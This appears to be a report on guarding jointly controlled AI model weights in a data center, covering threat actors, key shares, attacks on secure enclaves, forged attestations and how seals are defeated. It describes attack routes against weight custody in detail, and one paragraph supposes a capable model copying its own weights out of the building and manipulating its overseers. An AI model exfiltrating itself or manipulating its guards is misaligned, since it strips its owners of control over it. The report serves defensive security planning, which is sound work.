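# Multinational guards, seals and tamper-responsive enclosures for data centers holding jointly controlled AI weights

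## Jointly controlled weights and the threats to them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Several states could put a model under joint control, meaning that they own it together and agree that nobody runs, copies or changes it unless a set number of them vote in favor. But the file would still have to be kept on machines in a data center in one state, the host state.

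Physical custody means control over who can touch, open, move or replace those machines. It mostly uses old tools: guards and witnesses from several countries, cameras, seals that show whether a cabinet has been opened, and enclosures that erase the secrets they hold when someone breaks in. No group of states has announced that it holds a frontier model (one close to the limit of current capabilities) this way. Nearly all the evidence about whether it would work comes by analogy from nuclear inspections, the devices that banks use to guard cryptographic keys, and attacks on secure chips.

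### What the vote has to protect

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a plan for a joint civilian AI project, Brundage observes that weights are "just a list of numbers", so protecting them from theft means keeping them secret. Once they leak, that secrecy cannot be restored. Unlike stolen uranium, copied weights leave no shortfall for an inventory to reveal, because the original file stays in place. If the thief later wipes a drive in front of an inspector, the inspector can confirm what happened to that drive but not whether other drives hold copies. Whoever holds a copy can also retrain it, for example to remove safety behavior, and pass it on.

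Some developers publish their weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes doing so in tiers that depend on demonstrated safety. Joint control is for owners who don't want to publish their weights, or who want to decide together whether to publish them.

Copying is the worst breach, because whoever holds a copy outside the building can run it however the members vote. The host could also misuse the model without copying it, by running it on the joint machines for purposes nobody voted on, and nothing would be missing afterwards. Or someone could change the weights in place, so that the members keep voting to run a model that is no longer the one they tested. Brundage's notion of security covers all of these threats, since it includes theft, leaks, tampering and unauthorized use.

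Cryptography and chip design offer some protection even without guards. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's owner. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software is running, and the members could release a decryption key only to chips whose attestation they accept. Someone who can open the machine may still be able to bypass these protections.

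Multiparty computation lets several parties compute on data that none of them holds in full. In principle, the members could use it to run the model without a complete set of weights at any one site, but the model would run much more slowly and generate much more network traffic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the similar phrase "multiparty control" for a different mechanism, in which chips start a training run only after every party has cryptographically approved it. This gives each party a veto but does not split the data.

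A key share is one part of a split cryptographic key. The usual construction hides the key as a point on a curve and gives each member another point on it. If the curve is a cubic, any four members' points determine it and reveal the key, while three leave every possible key equally likely.

Key shares protect the weights only until four members unlock them to run the model. The unlocked weights sit in the memory of machines in the host state, and the shares no longer protect them from anyone who can read that memory. From then on, protection comes from the enclave, the walls and people around it, or both.

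### What the proposals for joint projects say

Plans for joint AI projects differ widely in how they would handle the weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most specific scheme, in a note that its author describes as work in progress. The paper defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Nine founding members, including the United States, would encrypt the weights, distribute the parts among themselves, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centers.

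The stated worry behind these measures is that the US might take full control of the data centers once AGI exists. The encryption scheme carries the condition "if technically feasible". A kill switch on American soil works only as long as the people who control the building leave it connected.

The voting rules in that note draw on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and fourteen listed types of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members. The AGI version would give the US 52 percent and require two-thirds of the votes, plus two-thirds of the founders, for major decisions such as releasing weights. Intelsat is good evidence that states will accept such rules, but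 much weaker evidence that the rules would hold for weights, because a member could take a copy of the weights, which was not possible with a satellite.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, instead propose housing their consortium at a single, heavily guarded site. The site would have no connection to outside networks and would be protected by biometric entry controls, video surveillance and patrols. Scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Nearly all of these measures guard against outsiders and staff. The paper addresses the threat from the host country only by proposing a neutral location, with Singapore as the example.

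*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves security to the host country. The joint project would put its clusters in the United States, American security agencies would handle physical, cyber and personnel protection, and the US government would probably make the decisions, with its allies consulting and free to leave. This is a coherent plan for keeping weights from China or from criminals, but it does not give the allies joint control of them.

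Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized powers to build frontier models without depending on the US or China. They warn that a foreign computing provider could plant vulnerabilities or manipulate a model's behavior, and add in a note that better hardware security might one day make it harder for providers to exploit their physical access. This concern is sound, but they apply it only to providers outside the partnership. The partnership would have only a few core facilities, so most members would keep their model in another country, and the blueprint has no plan for securing the weights there. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, would leave ultimate control with the member countries and use tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.

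### A worked example

None of these plans is detailed enough to test a seal or a guard roster against, so the following case is invented. Five states share one model, and one of them is the host. Running, copying or changing the model requires four of the five votes. Each state holds one key share, and any four shares unlock the weights. The model runs in one building with 1,000 server racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers.

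The model has one trillion parameters, which is another word for its weights, and each takes up two bytes:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive or in the memory of one modern rack. Each of the building's thousand racks could therefore run a whole copy, so a cheat would need to divert only 0.1 percent of the hardware.

Network links matter as much as storage devices small enough to carry out in a pocket. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, the whole weight file can be copied out in about 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, it takes about 185 days. If the members can hold all outgoing traffic to the slower rate and be sure that no other line exists, a thief has to carry the weights out on a storage device.

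With a threshold of four, three members who conspire still cannot reconstruct the key, but any two can block use of the model by refusing to take part. If two members lose their shares, the other three are locked out of the model. The other four members can also outvote the host and lawfully run the model in its territory against its wishes, though the host can always cut the power. Physical custody in a single building is far better at preventing unauthorized use than at guaranteeing authorized use.

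### Who might break the agreement

The attackers below are listed roughly in order of strength, which depends mostly on access. The intelligence service of a large non-member state could easily have more money and skill than a small member, but it starts without physical access to the site.

1. **An outside thief.** This could be a criminal group or a foreign service with nobody inside. It has to come in through the network or break into the building.
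2. **One insider.** A technician, researcher, guard or inspector already has a badge and a reason to be there. The standard warning is Klaus Fuchs, the German-born refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.
3. **Colluding insiders.** Rules that require two people in a room assume that one would report the other. If both are in on it, the rule gives them an alibi.
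4. **A member state acting covertly.** It holds a vote, a key share and legitimate places on the staff. Its insider can have professional training, technical support, and a home country that will not extradite.
5. **The host state acting covertly.** It controls the land, the power supply, the police, the customs post and the telephone lines, and it may have poured the concrete. It wants a copy, or secret use of the model, while it goes on looking like a loyal member.
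6. **The host state acting openly.** It sends soldiers and no longer cares who sees them.

In cryptography, a covert adversary is one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. The term fits the fourth and fifth entries. Imperfect inspection can still be useful against such a state, because inspectors only need to make discovery likely enough to deter it.

Even a host that joined in good faith might give way to outside pressure. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, expects a joint project of middle powers to meet American pressure that extends to trade and security cooperation.

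The model itself is a possible attacker of a different kind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a sufficiently capable model that copies its own weights out of the building. Limits on outgoing traffic would apply to it as they do to a human thief. But it might also manipulate its overseers, and the guards would then face an insider who does not know he is working for the model.

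### When the suspect owns the building

Ordinary advice on protecting weights covers the top of that list. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put AI companies below SL3 in July 2025, meaning they could not count on stopping cybercrime groups or insiders. Stopping determined states takes SL4 or SL5, and at the highest end companies may need help from their own state's security agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the same RAND work for the view that stopping state thieves may be impossible without government help.

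To follow this advice, a joint project would have to decide which government to ask for help. The host's agencies are best placed to help, but the other four members are worried about the host.

People who monitor nuclear treaties know this difficulty. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) wrote *Nuclear safeguards and security* as members of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose work included defeating seals and other security devices to find their weak points. They pointed out that in domestic nuclear security, the defender owns both the material and the building, and the attackers are usually few and limited in what they can do. In treaty monitoring, the suspected party is the state that signed the treaty. That state owns the material and the building and can use a nation's resources to cheat, while the inspectors spend much of their time outside.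 Johnston and colleagues called this a "backwards security problem" and complained that governments nonetheless treated treaty monitoring as an extension of domestic security, with much the same technology, people and strategies.

The reversal affects even small procedures. Inspectors sometimes may not touch the containers and can only watch while the facility's staff attach a seal meant to guard against those same staff. The inspectors need watching too. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues criticized the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors. That criticism is not evidence of the agency's current practice, but a joint data center would have to decide who vets a guard from another member state and whose decision counts.

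Members of a joint project would start with one advantage over those inspectors. They can write a permanent presence into the agreement before construction begins and insist on installing the seals and cameras themselves. A state with an existing nuclear program has far less reason to accept such terms. But the data center would still be on the host's territory, and the host would decide who can dig next to it.

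### Delay, detection, response and attribution

Whether a security measure works depends on which function it is meant to serve: delay, detection, response or attribution. A steel door delays an intruder but does not detect the intrusion. A seal allows an opening to be detected, perhaps weeks afterwards, but causes no delay. Response stops the attack or limits the damage, as when guards step in, members withhold their key shares, or a device erases its keys. Attribution establishes who carried out the attack, with enough evidence to convince governments that are reluctant to accept the finding.

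Delay and response depend on each other through time. Guards can interrupt a break-in only if

time to detect + time to respond < time the barrier holds

A cabinet that takes ten minutes to open is worth its price if the alarm sounds in the first minute and guards arrive within the next eight. If the only alarm is a seal that someone checks on Fridays, the ten-minute delay doesn't help, because a copy of the weights could be in another city before the check. Late detection can still deter a state that fears exposure, but it cannot recover the stolen weights.

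All four functions work in the familiar way against an outside thief, and the host's police are on the defenders' side. Against a covert host, detection and attribution matter more, because guards from the other members are unlikely to win a fight on its territory and the main penalty is political. Attribution is also hardest in this case. A broken seal on a rack could be the work of the host, a rival member that wants the host blamed, or an electrician who broke it by accident. The other members need records good enough to tell these apart, and the host will contest those records.

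In an open seizure, by contrast, detection and attribution add very little, because everybody knows at once what has happened and who is responsible. Help from abroad will not arrive in time, so protection depends on how long the barriers hold and whether something already inside the building can destroy the keys before the barriers fail.

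## What enclaves and cryptography leave to physical protection

How much guarding a joint data center needs depends on how well cryptography alone can protect the weights. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it does not protect data in use. Chip makers built enclaves to do that. In 2025, academic researchers broke the main server versions with custom-built circuit boards, the cheapest of which cost less than 50 euros.

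### From the storage drive to the accelerator

In the worked example, the weights start out as a two-terabyte encrypted file on the site's drives. A thief who steals a drive gets nothing usable without the key. The key exists only as five shares, and each member would keep its own in a hardware security module, a hardened device for storing keys. At this stage, most of the physical risk is therefore where the members store their shares. But whoever encrypted the file had access to the unencrypted weights while doing so.

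When four members vote to run the model, the natural place to combine their shares is an enclave in the joint building. Each member would first ask for an attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The processor records which software is running and signs the record with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret inside the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor. If everything matches, the member can encrypt its share so that only this enclave can open it. This works as long as the chip keeps its attestation key secret and the manufacturer has not helped anyone make a duplicate.

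With threshold decryption, the members could avoid ever assembling their master key. Each member uses its share of the key to do part of the decryption, and only the combined result is readable. This keeps the master key safe for next time, but the enclave still ends up with readable weights.

From the enclave, the weights go to the GPUs, the accelerator chips that run large models. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how this works on Nvidia's H100, partly by intercepting the communication between its components, because Nvidia has published few details. The GPU's protected mode works only with an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor in the same machine, and the weights reach that enclave first. An encryption engine inside the processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, so someone tapping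 the wires should see only ciphertext. The enclave and the GPU then agree on session keys, and the enclave sends the weights to the GPU in encrypted form.

The encryption ends inside the GPU, which must hold the weights as plaintext in its own memory to compute with them. That memory sits in the same package as the chip. The security of the weights then depends on the GPU's access controls and on how hard the package is to open. Nvidia's protected mode does not cover attackers who open the package and probe the memory. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That makes a technician with basic tools less of a worry, but a state laboratory could afford to ruin dozens of GPUs while practicing the attack.

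Each H100 in their test machine had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights in the worked example would fill 25 of them:

2,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 25 GPUs

Traffic between those GPUs also needs protection. Gu and colleagues tested only one GPU because their machine did not support the protected mode across several, and they discussed the multi-GPU version only in principle. Their experiments therefore did not cover the links between GPUs that a model of this size would depend on.

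Once the weights are decrypted, the key shares no longer protect them. The decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs, which could be months. If the host copies the weights or the file key during that time, it never needs the shares again. Its copy will keep working even if the other members split a new key and re-encrypt the file. They can prevent the joint machines from restarting by withholding their shares, but they cannot undo a leak from the current run.

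### Three attacks on server enclaves

The leading enclave products for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In September and October 2025, two research teams published three attacks on them. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September) | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | SGX on 3rd generation Intel Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | under €50 |
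| WireTap (September) | Georgia Tech, Purdue | SGX on 3rd generation Intel Xeon (DDR4) | under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (October) | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | SGX and TDX on 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 (DDR5) | under $1,000 |

The attacks all exploit the processors' deterministic encryption, which, as Sakurai explains, always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same memory address. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, which is enough to recover some secrets. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger method to cover a terabyte on servers.

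The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), described their attack and Battering RAM as complementary. WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality by reading encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity by redirecting memory addresses. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* adds that WireTap's interposer is made of second-hand electronics that anyone can buy.

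Earlier research put the cost of this kind of setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated and say hobbyists could build theirs with tweezers and a soldering iron. The lower price matters a great deal for criminals and lone insiders, but very little for a host state, which could always have paid $170,000.

The main constraints on a host state are access and time. KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff and government surveillance programs as possible routes to the motherboard, and it says the attack leaves no trace. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, which the machine's operator normally has. Schneier says TEE.fail takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15, and under 45 for WireTap. These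 estimates may not cover the same steps, but all of them would fit within an ordinary repair visit.

Neither team reported reading a large model out of a GPU. Their targets were the processor's memory and the keys in it.

### What a stolen attestation key is good for

Chuang and colleagues took a machine with Intel's highest trust rating and extracted a key that Intel uses to certify attestations. With that key they could sign an attestation for any software on any computer, without an enclave. They also extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside an enclave on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from malicious software on the same machine.

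The attack also defeats the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, without anyone opening a GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, then ran AI workloads with no enclave protection while passing Nvidia's check. SecurityWeek also reports that the attack relied on stolen attestation keys. It works because, as Gu and colleagues describe, the enclave on the main processor has full control over the GPU's configuration, so breaking that enclave also breaks the GPU's protection.

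The closest published analogy to jointly held weights is Secret Network, a blockchain. Its operators do not trust one another, but their machines share one master key, which is supposed to stay inside enclaves. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap team had already used a forged attestation to join the network's test version and receive its central secret.

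A host state could try the same attack on the joint project. It would buy an ordinary server, extract the attestation key in its own laboratory, and copy the encrypted weight file, which the guards may not watch closely because it is encrypted. At the next approved start, it would divert the members' connections to its own machine and present a forged attestation, and the members' software would send it the key shares. The guards in the joint building would see nothing unusual, because the attack happens elsewhere. To prevent this, the members have to accept attestations only from particular chips whose location they know.

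### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel repeated its 2021 statement that its memory encryption does not protect against physical interposers, and said it would not register a vulnerability. Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

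Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues note that vendors design server enclaves for data centers and leave physical security to the operator, while many customers buy them precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator. This partly explains the disagreement. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that memory encryption does cover passive attacks, such as analyzing memory modules offline, and that the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks applies to active tampering with a running machine. On the vendors' own account, then, the members of a joint project cannot rely on these enclaves for protection against a host that has access to the motherboards.

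Better hardware could change this. Intel says an integrity mode on its 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can give additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. It makes no such claim for attacks that only read memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it cannot fix the memory encryption of current processors with an update, so a full fix requires new chips. Sakurai considers waiting for them unrealistic as of 2026, since Intel discontinued the more resistant design partly because it was slow.

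### Attacks that need no physical access

Guards and seals cannot protect against every weakness in an enclave. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers combined several flaws to run their own code on the chip's security processor and read the secret seed used to derive its attestation key. Cameras and seals would not have detected the attack because it did not require opening a cabinet.

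Manufacturers can often repair software flaws remotely. Intel and AMD did so after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the team that later built Battering RAM. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* contrasts this with interposer attacks, which remain possible for the life of the hardware. A software update cannot make a seed secret again once someone has read it, so the members would have to stop trusting that processor. Physical custody protects against software flaws only indirectly, by limiting who can load software onto the machines.

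The same post argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they ship, and that a government could secretly compel them to hand over keys for particular machines. The post acknowledges that this is speculative. If it is right, a state with legal power over both the chip maker and the data center could defeat the enclave without an interposer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so the other members should worry about this most if the United States is the host.

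### Certificates of where a machine stands

An ordinary attestation identifies a genuine chip and the software on it, but not the chip's location. Since the 2025 attacks, several groups have worked on adding it.

Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the enclave's attestation with a signed record from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component that the data center's owner vouches for, and checks that both come from the same machine. They built a version on Google Cloud and proved that it resists relayed attestations even when the host's software is malicious, but the proof does not cover an owner who tampers with the hardware. They treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that a cloud company caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That argument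 is reasonable for a company with many customers, but weaker for a host state that wants sole control of a frontier model, because the state has much more to gain and no cloud business to protect.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft dated July 2026) sets out the format, and Intel has published software for creating and checking the endorsements. The owner, or somebody acting for the owner, signs the endorsement rather than Intel, and according to the draft it is only as trustworthy as its signer.

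The draft allows the signer and owner to be different parties, so each of the five members could issue its own endorsement after its staff had inspected a machine, and every member could demand all five endorsements before releasing a key share. But Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single one. Someone could remove a machine from the building the day after inspection, and its endorsements could remain valid for years. The draft recommends shorter periods, and the members of a joint project would want much shorter ones.

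TEE Anchor, which Sakurai developed at the Japanese company Acompany, applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although he could test the Arm version only in emulation. An organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages and can itself revoke that certificate. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. It also stops an attacker from forging an attestation with a key taken from a server bought elsewhere, because the forgery still carries the identifier of that server's chip, which the organization has not certified.

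Sakurai explicitly does not address attackers who can reach the organization's own machines through poor management or tampering before delivery. The organization has to deal with those attackers itself. All three systems therefore link a machine to a site that is supposed to be secure, but do not secure the site itself.

Lists of approved machines would still be worth having, because the host would need a key from a listed machine rather than from any suitable server in the world. But if a technician extracts even one listed processor's key during a repair, the host can forge attestations under an approved identity until somebody notices and revokes it. Intel's factory reset gives a machine a new identity, which should make keys stolen before delivery useless, provided the members' own staff watch the reset. From then on, the members need an unbroken record of who has handled each processor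 in a thousand racks.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the similarly named paper, comes closest to what a joint project would need. Its members, who do not trust one another, keep a shared register of where each chip is located. Adding a machine takes a majority vote and costly checks such as physical witnessing. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the level that relies on human witnesses is in operation, while continuous monitoring is still planned. According to the post, checking every processor by hand also does not scale. That is a serious problem for a network that anyone can join, but a much smaller one for a single building with a permanent international staff.

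### Computing without plaintext weights

Multiparty computation would avoid having the whole set of weights in one building at all. A simple version splits each weight *w* into five random-looking pieces that add up to it:

w = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ (modulo a large number)

Each member's site holds one piece, and any four pieces together reveal nothing about *w*. To add two hidden numbers, each site adds its own pieces. Multiplying two hidden numbers, *w* and *x*, is harder because the product contains terms such as w₁ × x₂, whose factors are at different sites. The sites have to exchange messages to compute the product without revealing their pieces. This version needs all five sites, but protocols based on points on a curve can work with four.

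A language model performs enormous numbers of multiplications in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each layer takes ten rounds of messages, and a round between five countries takes a tenth of a second:

100 layers × 10 rounds × 0.1 seconds = 100 seconds

That is the waiting time for one token, a word or part of a word, excluding computation time and any delay from the volume of data. The inputs are illustrative assumptions. Handling many requests at once would raise total output but not shorten the wait for any single answer.

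Moving all five machines into one building would remove nearly all of this delay, but it would also put every piece back on one host's territory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the same conflict for blockchain networks, where multiparty computation is slower and uses more network traffic, which discourages spreading machines around the world. Schneier calls both multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption "expensive, esoteric techniques".

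In return, the members would have a much easier guarding problem. No host could learn the weights by opening the machines on its own soil. Each state would protect its own piece with its own police and guards, which is ordinary domestic security rather than the backwards kind that Johnston and colleagues described. In the four-of-five version, a thief would have to break into sites in four countries.

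Each member would still be responsible to the others for guarding its piece. Whenever the model ran, the pieces would sit in the memory of networked machines, where they would be far more exposed than a key share in a safe. The members could replace all the pieces at regular intervals so that old ones no longer combine with new ones, but an attacker who collected four within one interval would have the weights permanently. The protocols with lower overhead also assume that every site follows the rules, and protecting against a member that deviates adds overhead.

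Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. The host could run the entire model in its own building without holding readable weights, while the members kept shares of the decryption key. If decryption took four shares, the members would have to cooperate to read each answer, so they would have control over every use of the model. But if one key covered both the answers and the weights, anyone who gathered four shares and a copy of the encrypted weights could decrypt the model. The host could also switch the machines off or run the wrong calculation, which the members would need a separate method to detect.

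Both techniques are far more practical for small secrets. A typical key has 256 bits, while the weights in the worked example have 16 trillion. The members could use multiparty computation to approve and carry out each key release, and run the model itself at normal speed on machines they guard.

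## Tamper-indicating seals

The interposer attacks on enclaves all begin with someone opening a server. A tamper-indicating seal is a small device that lets an inspector tell afterwards that a server has been opened. The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* notes that the agency's seals provide no physical protection and were not designed to.

People often confuse seals with locks, alarms and tags. Johnston and Warner, in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, distinguish them by function. A lock delays or discourages entry. An alarm reports entry immediately, which they consider unnecessary if nobody can respond at once. A tag identifies an object, though an attacker can "lift" it, or move it to another object unnoticed. A seal keeps evidence of entry until somebody inspects it. Like a tag, it needs a unique identifier, because otherwise an intruder could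 replace it with another of the same model.

To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then restore or replace it so that the inspector finds nothing wrong. Tearing the seal off does not defeat it, because the inspector will see that it is missing. Seals are therefore useful mainly against a host that cheats covertly.

An intact seal shows at most that nobody has opened the rack since it was sealed. If the host installed an interposer beforehand, the seal will stay intact even though the machine is compromised. The members would therefore have to inspect the inside of each machine first. From then on, seals can help preserve what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing has changed since the last verification.

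### The seals that nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023. *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's bulletin, gives about 27,900 for 2021. More than 17,000 of those were passive seals, which need no electric power.

The traditional passive seal is the metal cap, in use since the 1960s. Before issuing one, IAEA staff record the markings on its inner surfaces, which include random scratches and smears of solder. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes the rest of the procedure. The inspector loops a multistranded wire around whatever needs sealing, threads it between the seal's base and cap, and snaps the two together. At a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare its markings with the earlier images. This keeps the comparison out of the host's reach,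 but staff can find a counterfeit only after the inspector has left the site.

The IAEA is gradually replacing the metal cap with the field verifiable passive seal (FVPS), according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The FVPS is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched on its surfaces, and closes without tools. When attaching one, the inspector enters its location into a special reader and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the images on the spot.

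The COBRA seal uses a cable of many optical fibers in place of the wire. Both ends go into the seal body, and closing it cuts some of the fibers at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, the uncut fibers form a pattern unique to that seal. A camera records the pattern at installation, and inspectors compare it with a new image at each visit without removing the seal. Reflective metal particles in the plastic body form a second random pattern. In 2016, the IAEA was deploying about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually alongside metal caps.

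The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light through a fiber loop about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the seal records the time, date and duration. A cryptographic key inside the unit establishes its identity, and the unit erases that key if someone opens the housing. Inspectors can read the log with a dedicated reader or query the seal remotely. A newer model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has started to replace the EOSS and was in eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

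Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often protects a likely diversion route with two devices, such as two different types of seal or a seal and a camera, so that no single trick or fault would defeat both. If each device independently detects half of all tampering, together they detect three quarters.

### Sealing a thousand racks

A seal may not reveal that someone has entered the container without opening the seal, so the IAEA requires its inspectors to examine the enclosure and the wire or fiber as well as the seal. For some containers, inspectors map the closure weld with a laser and scan it again later, which would reveal cutting and rewelding.

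Server racks are much flimsier. They typically have perforated doors for airflow, removable panels, and openings for cables and sometimes coolant pipes. A seal on the front door would not reveal that a technician had taken off a side panel. The members of the joint project would need to use racks that open only at the sealed points or seal the individual servers inside.

Checking the seals would also take a lot of work. With one seal on each rack and a weekly check of every seal, the building in the worked example would need:

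1,000 seals × 52 weeks = 52,000 checks a year

That is twice the number the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2023. If each takes three minutes, one round takes 50 hours. Visiting inspectors could hardly keep that up, but a permanent international staff could.

Electronic seals would save most of this labor. Up to 32 EOSS units can share one connection, so 32 connections would be enough for all the racks. Since each fiber loop can be more than a kilometer long, the members could also run one loop through a row of 20 racks and use only 50 seals. But then they could tell only which row had a broken loop, and every repair would unseal all 20 racks.

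Some nuclear stores no longer seal each container and instead use laser curtains, which detect anything entering a defined area. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed them at five facilities in four states. They suit a spent fuel store that people rarely need to enter, but technicians in a data center would constantly set them off.

### How quickly attackers defeat them

The best-known public tests of seals come from the Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both American national laboratories. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) deals mainly with computers and storage media, which makes it a closer analogy here than most. It reports attacks that defeated all 94 seals studied. The 132 attacks took between 3 seconds and about two hours each, and one person could carry all the tools.

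Johnston and Warner give results for 244 designs, with prices that varied by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and 19 percent, or about 46 designs, played a role in nuclear safeguards. The figures are for one person using low-tech methods:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
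| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |

A seal's cost correlated only weakly (0.10) with the time needed to defeat it. On the fitted line, each additional $100 in cost corresponded to 27 more seconds. More advanced technology helped only slightly. Johnston and colleagues, who had defeated at least 20 seals then in use for nuclear purposes, wrote in 2005 that high-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than many cheap mechanical ones.

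These results call for some caution. The attack times are for a practiced person working on the seal itself, and don't include getting past guards and cameras to reach it. The team was also promoting its own alternative designs, two of them patented, so it had some interest in showing that existing seals fail. Neither set of results identifies individual products, so they give no attack time for the metal cap or the EOSS. Even so, a host state has more money, time and skill than this small team had. If the team could defeat most of these seals in minutes, the members should assume that the host could learn to do the same.

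The tests are also old, and the IAEA has changed its seals since then. An independent body assesses every seal the agency authorizes. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a favorable result as a condition for deployment. But it also explains that by the time a seal reaches this test, member states have invested so much that a failure can waste years of work, which gives everyone involved a reason to hope the seal passes. Testing during the design stage reduces this problem, and the agency obtained an improved adhesive seal that way.

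No independent attack test of the FVPS or the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal appears to be public. The IAEA reports more than 99.9 percent availability for its electronic seals and other field equipment in the year to June 2025. That figure reflects how rarely the equipment breaks down and does not show how hard the seals are to defeat.

### Fooling the inspector

According to Johnston and Warner, defeating a seal is mostly a matter of fooling people. Unlike a safecracker, who has to get through steel, an attacker only has to leave behind something the inspector will accept. A counterfeit therefore has to look right and perhaps appear to behave correctly, but its internal workings can be completely different.

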